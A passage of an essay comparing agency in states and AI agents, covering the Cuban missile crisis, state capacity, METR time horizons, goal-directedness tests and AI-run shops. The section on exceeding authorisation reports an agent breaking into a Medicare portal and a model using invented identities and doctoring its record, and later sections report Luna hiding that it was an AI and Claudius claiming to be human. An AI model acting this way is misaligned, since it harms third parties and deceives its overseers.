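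The only stable solution is for each side to choose at random, with fixed probabilities. Call the chance of missiles *p*. On average, close inspection is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and casual inspection is worth −*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 0.6. The United States would always inspect casually if *p* were lower and always inspect closely if it were higher. A similar calculation gives the chance of close inspection.

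With these numbers, which are only illustrative, a perfectly rational state would sometimes search casually and miss something. So the failure to fly over western Cuba in September doesn't by itself prove that the government was disorganized. The ten-day delay in October is better evidence, because it made no difference to the United States which agency employed the pilot.

Bendor and Hammond also reject the idea that organisations with simple routines must behave in simple, predictable ways. Chess itself is a counterexample, since it has six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, and nobody will ever exhaust the possible games. Nor do the limits of individual officials carry over directly to the organisation. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work independently on the same key component. If each of *n* teams has a probability *p* of finishing on time,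 and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Four teams that each have an even chance of succeeding give the Navy a 94 per cent chance that at least one will. Whoever set up the four teams was using a routine to make the organisation more reliable than any of its parts, so grading shouldn't treat every routine as a lapse in agency.

### What the tapes and archives changed

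Bendor and Hammond's objections are mainly about logic. Historians have since also corrected some of the facts, helped by Kennedy's secret recordings of the ExCom's meetings and by Soviet sources that became available from the late 1980s.

Allison described Robert Kennedy as looking for an alternative to the air strike from the outset. But on the tape of the first day, Kennedy wonders aloud whether the United States could stage an incident as a pretext for invading. People changed their minds during that week, which a model of officials defending fixed interests doesn't predict. McNamara's position is also hard to explain with that model, because he opposed the generals of his own department.

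The Soviet ships carrying missiles turned back on 23 October, as the journalist Michael Dobbs showed in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008). They were hundreds of miles from the blockade on 24 October, when they are often said to have stopped just short of it. The ExCom expected an invasion to meet about 20,000 Soviet troops, but there were roughly twice as many, equipped with short-range nuclear weapons. In the rational-actor account, the United States weighed the consequences of each option, but it badly misjudged those of an invasion.

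The largest correction to the public account is that the United States secretly traded away its missiles in Turkey. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that they would be gone within months, provided that Moscow kept the deal quiet. Several members of the ExCom, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, didn't know about it, and neither did the Turkish government. The United States had made a bargain with its main enemy that most of its own people would have sincerely denied.

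Some evidence of disunity within the government has also weakened. In his written instruction of August 1962, Kennedy only asked what could be done to remove the missiles from Turkey, although for years people said that he had ordered them out before the crisis and that officials had ignored him. Allison suspects that the Navy never moved the blockade closer to Cuba, even though Kennedy wanted it moved, but he infers this from where and when ships met and admits that his version is speculative.

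The surviving evidence suggests that the government was much more united in its aim than in carrying it out. Its declared aim throughout the crisis was to get the missiles out, and even officials who disagreed bitterly about bombing came to share it. But when McNamara asked the head of the Navy, Admiral George Anderson, what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, Anderson waved the Navy's manual and said it was all in there, and McNamara replied that he wanted to know what Anderson was going to do now.

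People usually cite that exchange as an example of a divided government, and rightly. But McNamara was there because he and Kennedy knew that routines might defeat the purpose of the blockade and were checking them one by one, though they missed the air-sampling flight. A government that notices this danger and catches most of the problems is more goal-directed than one that follows its routines without checking them.

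### Is the state a person?

None of this settles whether the state had an aim of its own. In *The state as person in international theory* (2004), Alexander Wendt observes that nearly all scholars of international relations write as if states had beliefs, interests and identities, though they disagree about almost everything else. Many would say they don't mean this literally, but Wendt argues that states are real persons in a limited sense, because they have intentions that can't be reduced to those of their individual members. He also compares states with living organisms and raises the possibility that they have some form of consciousness, but this has persuaded far fewer people.

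The usual alternative is to call state personhood a useful fiction. *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism*, a sceptical account, traces this defence to the economist Milton Friedman's view that a theory's assumptions needn't be true if its predictions are good. On this view, we may treat China as a person that needs security if doing so yields hypotheses that the evidence supports.

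The fiction has a mixed record in the missile crisis. It predicted that a weaker navy wouldn't force a blockade, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to Maultsby's flight. If it works for some of a state's actions and fails for others, we need an explanation of where it will work. The obvious explanation is that it works where something in the government really does connect information and aims to action, as the ExCom did for the blockade, and fails where nothing does. If so, it isn't purely a fiction, because it works only where that connection is real.

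Other critics think that Wendt goes too far in the opposite direction. *Beware of organicism* (Neumann 2004) takes up Wendt's claim that states have a sense of self, which Wendt understands as a kind of story. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) doubts that any state is the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. The first point is true, but no human being would meet that standard either. The second is a reason to welcome divided governments, but it has no bearing on whether they are agents.

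The best evidence for Wendt's modest claim comes from after the crisis. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and died thirteen months later. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon kept the promise, though Nixon had been Kennedy's opponent. Both presidents and the Soviet Union treated it as a promise made by the United States, even if one can also say that each president separately decided to keep it.

### Wanting and being able

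A state might be controlled by other states or by its own society. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger argued in 1981 that even democratic states often act on their officials' preferences when these differ from what the most powerful groups in society want. Theda Skocpol argued similarly in 1985 against theories that treated the state as an arena where classes and interest groups fight. Both call this state autonomy. In 1962 Kennedy's autonomy from society was limited, since his promises to voters had ruled out doing nothing. He had more autonomy when he acted in secret, and could trade away the missiles in Turkey without defending the trade in an election campaign.

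A state's autonomy is different from its capacity, which is its ability to carry out decisions. Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko had more autonomy from its society than Switzerland, but far less capacity. Mobutu ruled for more than thirty years and answered to almost nobody at home, but in the early 1990s his unpaid soldiers rioted and looted the capital. Swiss voters can overturn a law that parliament has passed, but if the law survives, officials can collect the tax or build the tunnel it calls for.

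Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), measure state capacity, distinguishing the ability to raise revenue, to use force and to administer. No single statistic captures these, so they combine many indicators to estimate the hidden quantity most likely to lie behind all of them. Their index covers 177 countries from 1960 to 2015, according to Our World in Data (2023). The Niskanen Center's *State capacity and liberal democracy* reports a correlation of 0.91 between this index and a measure built from entirely different indicators, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

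Such an index measures efficacy well but the rest of the agency profile poorly, because a national score for 1962 averages over everything the United States did that year. It can't show that one of the most capable air forces in the world gave the president a wrong answer because of a word in a manual.

### A debt that outlived the governments that owed it

Between 1924 and 1930 Germany sold bonds to foreign investors, most of them American, partly to pay reparations for the First World War. The Nazis suspended payments. After the Second World War, West Germany and the Allies agreed on a repayment schedule, but put off the interest for 1945 to 1953 until Germany reunified, though nobody knew when or whether it would. The postponed interest came to about €150 million, according to Fox News' *Germany to settle outstanding WWI debt*.

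Germany reunified in 1990, and the payments resumed. The last one, $94 million according to Time, fell on 3 October 2010, exactly twenty years after reunification and almost 92 years after the end of the war. It went to bondholders, so it wasn't strictly a reparations payment.

Germany remained the debtor from 1924 to 2010, but its intention to pay did not last throughout, because one government in between refused. Creditors also had their own reasons for keeping the claim alive. The ministers of 2010 accepted that Germany owed the money, although they hadn't borrowed it and the republic that had borrowed it collapsed in 1933. A company that stopped paying for that long would usually have gone into liquidation, and the debt of a stallholder in Lomé might well have ended when the stallholder died.

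The 1953 agreement is better evidence of a long planning horizon. In it, a government committed its successors to act if a certain event occurred, and they did so when it occurred 37 years later.

### The state's profile

These grades are for the United States government and are based mainly on its conduct in the crisis. The German debt supports the grade for planning horizon.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
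|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Medium to high | It held to one declared aim for thirteen days, but its agencies also defended their own territory, and it rarely has one overriding aim |
| Autonomy | High | No other state could veto its decisions, although promises to voters narrowed its leaders' choices |
| Adaptability | Medium | Its leaders gave up the air strike within days, while manuals, war plans and flight schedules stayed as they were |
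| Efficacy | Very high | It could tax a continent, blockade an island and destroy a rival state |
| Planning horizon | Very long | Promises and debts can bind later governments, though elections pull leaders' attention to the next few months |
| Generality | Very high | It runs courts, armies, pensions and diplomacy at the same time, most of them competently |

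## A single AI agent at work

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model alone can't open a file or send an email, so developers add a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. We grade the model, the scaffold and any notes the agent keeps as a single agent, but not the developer or the user. Unlike a firm or a state, the agent has no officials or employees, so nobody needs to ask whether its decisions are really its members' decisions.

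### A model in a loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop's payment page keeps failing. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes some reasoning, then a command to open the error log. The scaffold runs the command and adds the log to the text so far. The model reads the longer text and writes its next command, perhaps to try a payment with a test card. The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished, the user interrupts, or the agent reaches a limit on time or text.

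The agent's goals come from several people at different times. Training gives the model general tendencies, such as being helpful and not taking too long. A product's developer adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, which might forbid the shop's agent from touching customer records. The user then makes the request.

An agent's instructions can conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund, with a system prompt to maximise profit followed immediately by a user message to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. These models are about a year old, but the result shows that knowing all of an agent's instructions isn't always enough to predict what it will pursue.

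Most of what an agent works out during a task disappears afterwards unless something saves it.

| | During a task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets | Stay fixed | Stay the same until the developer trains a new version |
| The text of the task so far | Grows with every step | Disappears, unless the scaffold saves it |
| Files, notes and sent messages | The agent can create and change them | Remain, and a later run may be able to read them |

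An agent that keeps notes has no memory of earlier sessions beyond those notes. It can avoid repeating a mistake if the notes mention the mistake and the scaffold shows it the relevant entry.

### Twenty-seven hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates agents' time horizons, the lengths of task they can complete, in hours of skilled human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

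*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The "50 per cent time horizon", *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If *b* were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person just under seven hours.

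The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is partly an average over easy and hard tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

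The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour horizon. The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

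The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon may not always reflect the same improvement in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

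Time horizons are still evidence about planning, because METR doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task takes connected steps towards a goal, as in repairing a complicated program where each fix reveals a new fault and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

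But the agent doesn't have to work for 27 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also self-contained, with a clear test of success, and the people METR times are new to them, like a freelancer on the first day. When Craig Barrett set out to halve Intel's manufacturing costs two years in a row, he had no such test to check his plan against each day.

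Agents do worse on ordinary work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks. Agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that take two to four hours, and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such figures that the best-known AI charts are misleading. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

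Naam's ratios depend on converting scores from a different index into METR's hours, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible for anybody. Even so, a 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours is far short of a 50 per cent success rate on 27-hour tasks. For planning in a messy workplace, a few hours is probably the better estimate of how long a task an agent can complete about half the time.

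### Forty-five seconds

People rarely let AI agents work for as long as the agents can. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on data Anthropic published in early 2026 about how people use Claude Code. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before its turn ended. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

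The increase was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, so better models can't be the only cause. Users also had to let the agent keep working. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, reports that the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

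A short turn doesn't always mean low autonomy, because an agent that stops after 45 seconds may have finished rather than needed help. Anthropic also warns, in a report quoted on the website Ftrain, against comparing its running times directly with METR's time horizons, which come from tests without human interruptions or real consequences.

Longer runs give an agent more freedom over how to do a job, but somebody else still chooses the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide which systems to release.

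### Unable, or not trying?

If the shop's agent never finds the fault in the payment page, it may have lacked the skill, or it may have stopped looking too soon. Only stopping too soon would count against its goal-directedness. The formal measure used with the mouse and the cheese doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it scores behaviour without accounting for how well the mouse could have done.

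Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate them in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested eight models in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block any number of times, but the readings are typically off by about 10 per cent, so a careful model measures each block several times.

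To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by a builder that makes errors of the same size and always uses the two blocks that seem tallest. The score compares this simulated builder with the real one:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

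For example, suppose randomly chosen pairs average 15 centimetres, a builder with the model's measuring skill would average 16.2, and the model's towers average 15.9. The model's towers are 0.9 centimetres above the random average and the builder's would be 1.2 above it, so the model's score is 0.9 divided by 1.2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

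Most models fell short of 1 on at least some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a worse tower than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level of its full ability.

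The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar in a test where the tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. This consistency suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model.

A low score may not mean that a model lacks goals. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block only once may be giving up some accuracy to meet those goals, much as a plumber gives up some profit to keep evenings free. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that are now well out of date, so the scores matter less than the method.

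A follow-up paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, the task of crossing a grid to reach a target square. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity to recover a map of where it placed itself and the target. The map was coarse, but the model's moves broadly fitted it. A wrong move on the real grid can therefore be sensible on the model's map, in which case the error comes from inaccurate knowledge of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the target.

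In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. This looks more like habit than pursuit of a goal. Counting successes would miss small mistakes like this, because the model nearly always reached the target anyway.

### Inheriting somebody else's drift

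An agent may start with the right goal and drift from it as it works. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent tested drifted to some degree when it worked for a long time under pressure to pursue a different goal.

Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in the simulated fund. They instructed the agent to maximise profit, then gave it news reports and stakeholder messages urging it to care about emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stuck to maximising profit almost perfectly.

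The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted and had the model continue it. Several models that had resisted the pressure on their own now drifted too. In a longer version, most of them identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but didn't sell all the green shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio.

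Another experiment changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, as if their previous 15 steps influenced them more than their new instructions. An agent that looks very persistent may therefore be holding on to its goal or copying its own earlier behaviour, and an observer can tell which only if the goal changes.

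### Designing a new test

To pursue a goal well, an agent sometimes has to devise its own method. For its November report, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

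None of this shows that models can't be original. They have made rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and developers can reward the model for each success. Developers find it much harder to reward good judgement about which research idea deserves a month's work, because nobody knows whether the idea was worth it until the month is over. For now, an agent that needs a really new approach to research will often do better if a person suggests one.

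### Doing more than the task allowed

Several AI agents went beyond what anyone had authorised in 2026. The best known was working on a health research task for OpenAI (Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened public and non-public files. The break-in happened on 18 June, but OpenAI didn't tell the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

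The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded a more elaborate case in July. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Fourie recounts that, when challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute found no resulting harm. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the test doesn't show how it behaves in normal use.

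### Whose goal was it?

One explanation for these incidents is that the agents had goals of their own, such as gaining access or avoiding supervision. Another is over-persistence, meaning that they pursued an assigned goal too hard and ignored the limits on how to reach it. Similarly, an employee who climbs through an office window to finish a report on time is still pursuing the assigned goal, though the employer would still want to prevent such entry.

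Fourie treats the British case as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help an agent reach its assigned goal. An instrumental goal should disappear when it stops being useful. If an agent broke into the portal even though it could get the same health data by a permitted route, over-persistence would be a poor explanation. If it took the permitted route, there would be no reason to think it wanted access to the portal for its own sake.

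By this standard, the Medicare breach looks like over-persistence, because a health research task might need files from a health portal. The invented identities in the British test may fit too, since Mythos 5 used them while pursuing the goal that the test had set. Over-persistence would be a weaker explanation if an agent broke a rule during a task and denied it when asked after finishing, because the lie would not help with the task. The lie might come from a tendency to produce reports that people approve of, which training could have rewarded even though neither the developer nor the user would have asked for it.

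Such a tendency would be the strongest candidate for a goal of the agent's own. Its origin in training doesn't rule this out, because List's conditions don't require an agent to choose its goals, and people don't choose their appetites either. The test is whether the tendency explains behaviour that nobody's instructions explain.

Over-persistence raises an agent's grade on one part of its profile more than on others. It shows that the agent keeps going when blocked and will act without approval, but not that it would have started anything by itself.

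### Bacteria, cats and language models

Some theorists would reject the exercise because they think language models aren't agents at all. Barandiaran and Almendros reached this conclusion in 2025, using three conditions that Fourie sets out. They belong to the enactivist tradition, which bases agency on how living things maintain themselves.

- Individuality: an agent marks itself off from its surroundings and doesn't depend on an observer to draw the boundary.
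- Normativity: things can go well or badly for it by standards that come from its own conditions of existence.
- Interactional asymmetry: it actively regulates its dealings with its environment and isn't merely pushed around by it.

A bacterium meets all three conditions because it builds and repairs its own membrane, dies without food, and swims towards sugar. A language model seems to do badly on each. Engineers decide whether "the system" is the parameters, one conversation or the whole scaffold. A wrong answer may matter to the user, but the model has no equivalent of starving. The model also produces nothing until it receives text.

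Functionalists reply that agency depends on what a system's states do, not on what keeps the system alive. The agent meets List's conditions, whether or not it can die, if something in it tracks the fault in the payment page, something else makes it seek a repair, and the two together produce its commands. Functionalists such as Floridi and Sanders also put agency on a spectrum from simple interaction to richer kinds, so a system can be an agent without resembling an animal.

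The reply works best against the third condition, at least once a task has started. An agent in a loop chooses which file to open and which test to run, so it partly controls what it will read next. The reply is weaker against the second condition, because nothing that happens during a task is good or bad for the agent in the way that running out of cash is bad for a small firm. But the enactivist conditions also raise problems for firms and states, since the law draws a company's boundary. Anyone who uses these conditions to exclude AI agents will have to explain why Intel still counts as an agent.

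van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, take a position in between. They don't require life or consciousness, but they do require that what an agent does depends on what it, as an individual, has learned and done. A cat that has taken to pushing mugs off tables is an agent partly because that habit is its own, and its owners move their mugs accordingly. Language models in 2024 didn't qualify, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that a model with the right kind of memory and tools might.

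This is a better objection to today's agents than the enactivist one, because an agent can have more or less of a history of its own. Two copies of the same model differ only in their text, notes and tools. An agent that starts every task with no record of earlier ones has almost no history of its own, while one with a year of notes about a single company's software has some, even though its parameters never changed.

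### The AI agent's profile

These grades are for a single agent that runs on one of the best public models of late 2026 and has ordinary tools, such as a browser, a file system and a place to run code.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Medium to high | In tests, most recent models hold an assigned goal under pressure, but they can inherit another agent's drift, and some agents overstep limits |
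| Autonomy | Low to medium | It can choose its own methods for minutes or hours, but somebody else usually sets the task and can stop it |
| Adaptability | Medium | It changes its approach quickly within a task, but later tasks benefit only through saved notes or retraining |
| Efficacy | Low to medium | It can write software and, in the worst cases, enter a government portal, but it depends on tools and accounts that others provide |
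| Planning horizon | Short, but lengthening fast | It completes connected tasks worth up to about 27 hours of skilled work in tests, and much shorter ones in messy conditions |
| Generality | High but uneven | One model can program, do mathematics and research health data, but its skill varies greatly between fields and it is weaker where success is hard to check |

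## A shop and a café managed by AI agents

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, opened a shop in its home city and a café in Stockholm, and put an AI agent in charge of each. Unlike METR's tests of AI agents, in which the task ends and somebody checks the answer, running a shop is ongoing work. The manager has to notice that the candles aren't selling, remember what is already on order, and do the same again next month.

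The grades here are for each business, made up of the AI manager, its tools and notes, and the people who work behind the counter. Andon Labs counts as an outsider. It owns both businesses and can switch off either manager, so it is their principal.

### A fridge in the lunchroom

Andon Labs had earlier tested an AI agent on a smaller shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes this shop, which was in Anthropic's office lunchroom and run by an agent called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

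The second phase used newer models and better tools. For example, Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item before pricing it. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's management.

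A checklist helped more. Anthropic's staff made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory.

Anthropic also suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius had two goals, making a profit because of its instructions and pleasing people because of its training, and colleagues who wanted free snacks appealed to the second.

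### What the agents decided

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000, a payment card and internet access. Luna's instructions were to set up a shop there and run it profitably, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. It designed the brand, commissioned a mural and stocked books, games, prints and candles. It ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

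Mona, the AI agent that manages the Stockholm café, runs on Google's Gemini and started with about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. According to Fortune (2026), Mona also screened barista applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers.

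| Decision or task | Who handled it |
|---|---|
| Opening a shop or a café, and where | Andon Labs |
| Signing the leases | Andon Labs |
| Stock, prices, opening hours and branding | The agent |
| Suppliers and permits | The agent |
| Choosing staff | The agent, though Andon Labs is the shop workers' legal employer |
| Serving customers and restocking shelves | Human staff |
| Dismissing an employee | The agent recommended it after a prompt, and people at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out |

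Setting up a shop or café is a much wider job than fixing a payment page, and the agents did it well, though they weren't always honest. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't tell some job applicants it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Nobody had asked Luna to hide this. The concealment served its assigned goal of opening a shop, so it resembles, on a much smaller scale, the over-persistence of the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

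### Fewer than ten purchases a day

Neither business has made a profit. The café started well, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered its first two weeks. But by 12 May it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hoped that most of this spending was on one-off setup costs. In November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

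The San Francisco shop had made sales but no profit by August. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described it as having no customers and losing money fast. In early December, a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21 on a screen in the shop. If that was what remained of the $100,000, Luna had spent almost three-quarters of it in eight months, but it could equally be the shop's sales.

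These losses can't show how capable the agents are, because there is no control group. In Togo, researchers could compare trained owners with similar owners who had no training, but nobody opened a second boutique on the same street with a human manager and the same $100,000. A person might have lost money there too, since the rent of $7,500 a month would alone have used up the budget in just over thirteen months. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, Andon Labs itself blames high rent and the cost of staff, and says that the agents' work has improved with each better model.

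Similar agents do well in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run a vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The simulated business doesn't have to pay $7,500 a month in rent or rely on employees who might not turn up.

Andon Labs also tried newer models on real businesses with no human help. On 30 November 2026, each of three models devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The totals below add up the results for each business listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

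| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by profit without selling anything, because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have ranked higher. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model pursued profit hardest, and 77 hours is too short to judge a new business. The experiment does show that the models can now set up a working company by themselves, which is some evidence that Luna and Mona could have done most of what Andon Labs credits them with.

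### Eggs without a stove

Mona's worst fault was over-ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a few staff. On some days it ordered too much bread. On others it ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent's input no longer shows that it placed the order.

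If the window holds *W* words and the business produces *r* words of emails, chats and receipts a day, the agent loses anything older than *W*/*r* days unless it can recover it from its notes. With a window of 700,000 words and a café that produces 50,000 a day, the agent can see back only 14 days. If it checks the napkins every three weeks, then without notes it has no record of the previous check and may order another few thousand.

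Café work goes in cycles, which makes the problem worse. Today's bread order should depend on how much was left over yesterday, and next month's glove order on how many boxes are still in the cupboard. A coding agent can usually recover from a gap in its memory by rereading the code, since the code shows the current state of the job. Mona can't open the cupboard to check, so it has to rely on its records or ask a barista.

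Memory doesn't explain everything on the list, though. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches. A perfect record of past orders would not have prevented either mistake, because Mona didn't understand what the kitchen could do with the ingredients. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

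### Late for 17 shifts out of 23

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. The company said that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had done so before.

Luna had written a staff handbook six days before it hired the employee. Under its lateness rule, according to TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would bring dismissal. The employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. At that rate, the third late arrival would be expected around the fourth shift, so the rule should have led to a formal warning almost at once.

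In another incident, the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). Luna also told the employee to stop when they were about to leave the shop unattended. Over several months, it issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no steps towards dismissing the employee.

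People at Andon Labs eventually intervened. They asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal. It advised that a person deliver the news in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026), and a person did. Luna was then too quick to recommend a replacement, who had missed the first interview appointment and may not have been qualified.

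### A rule that nobody looked up

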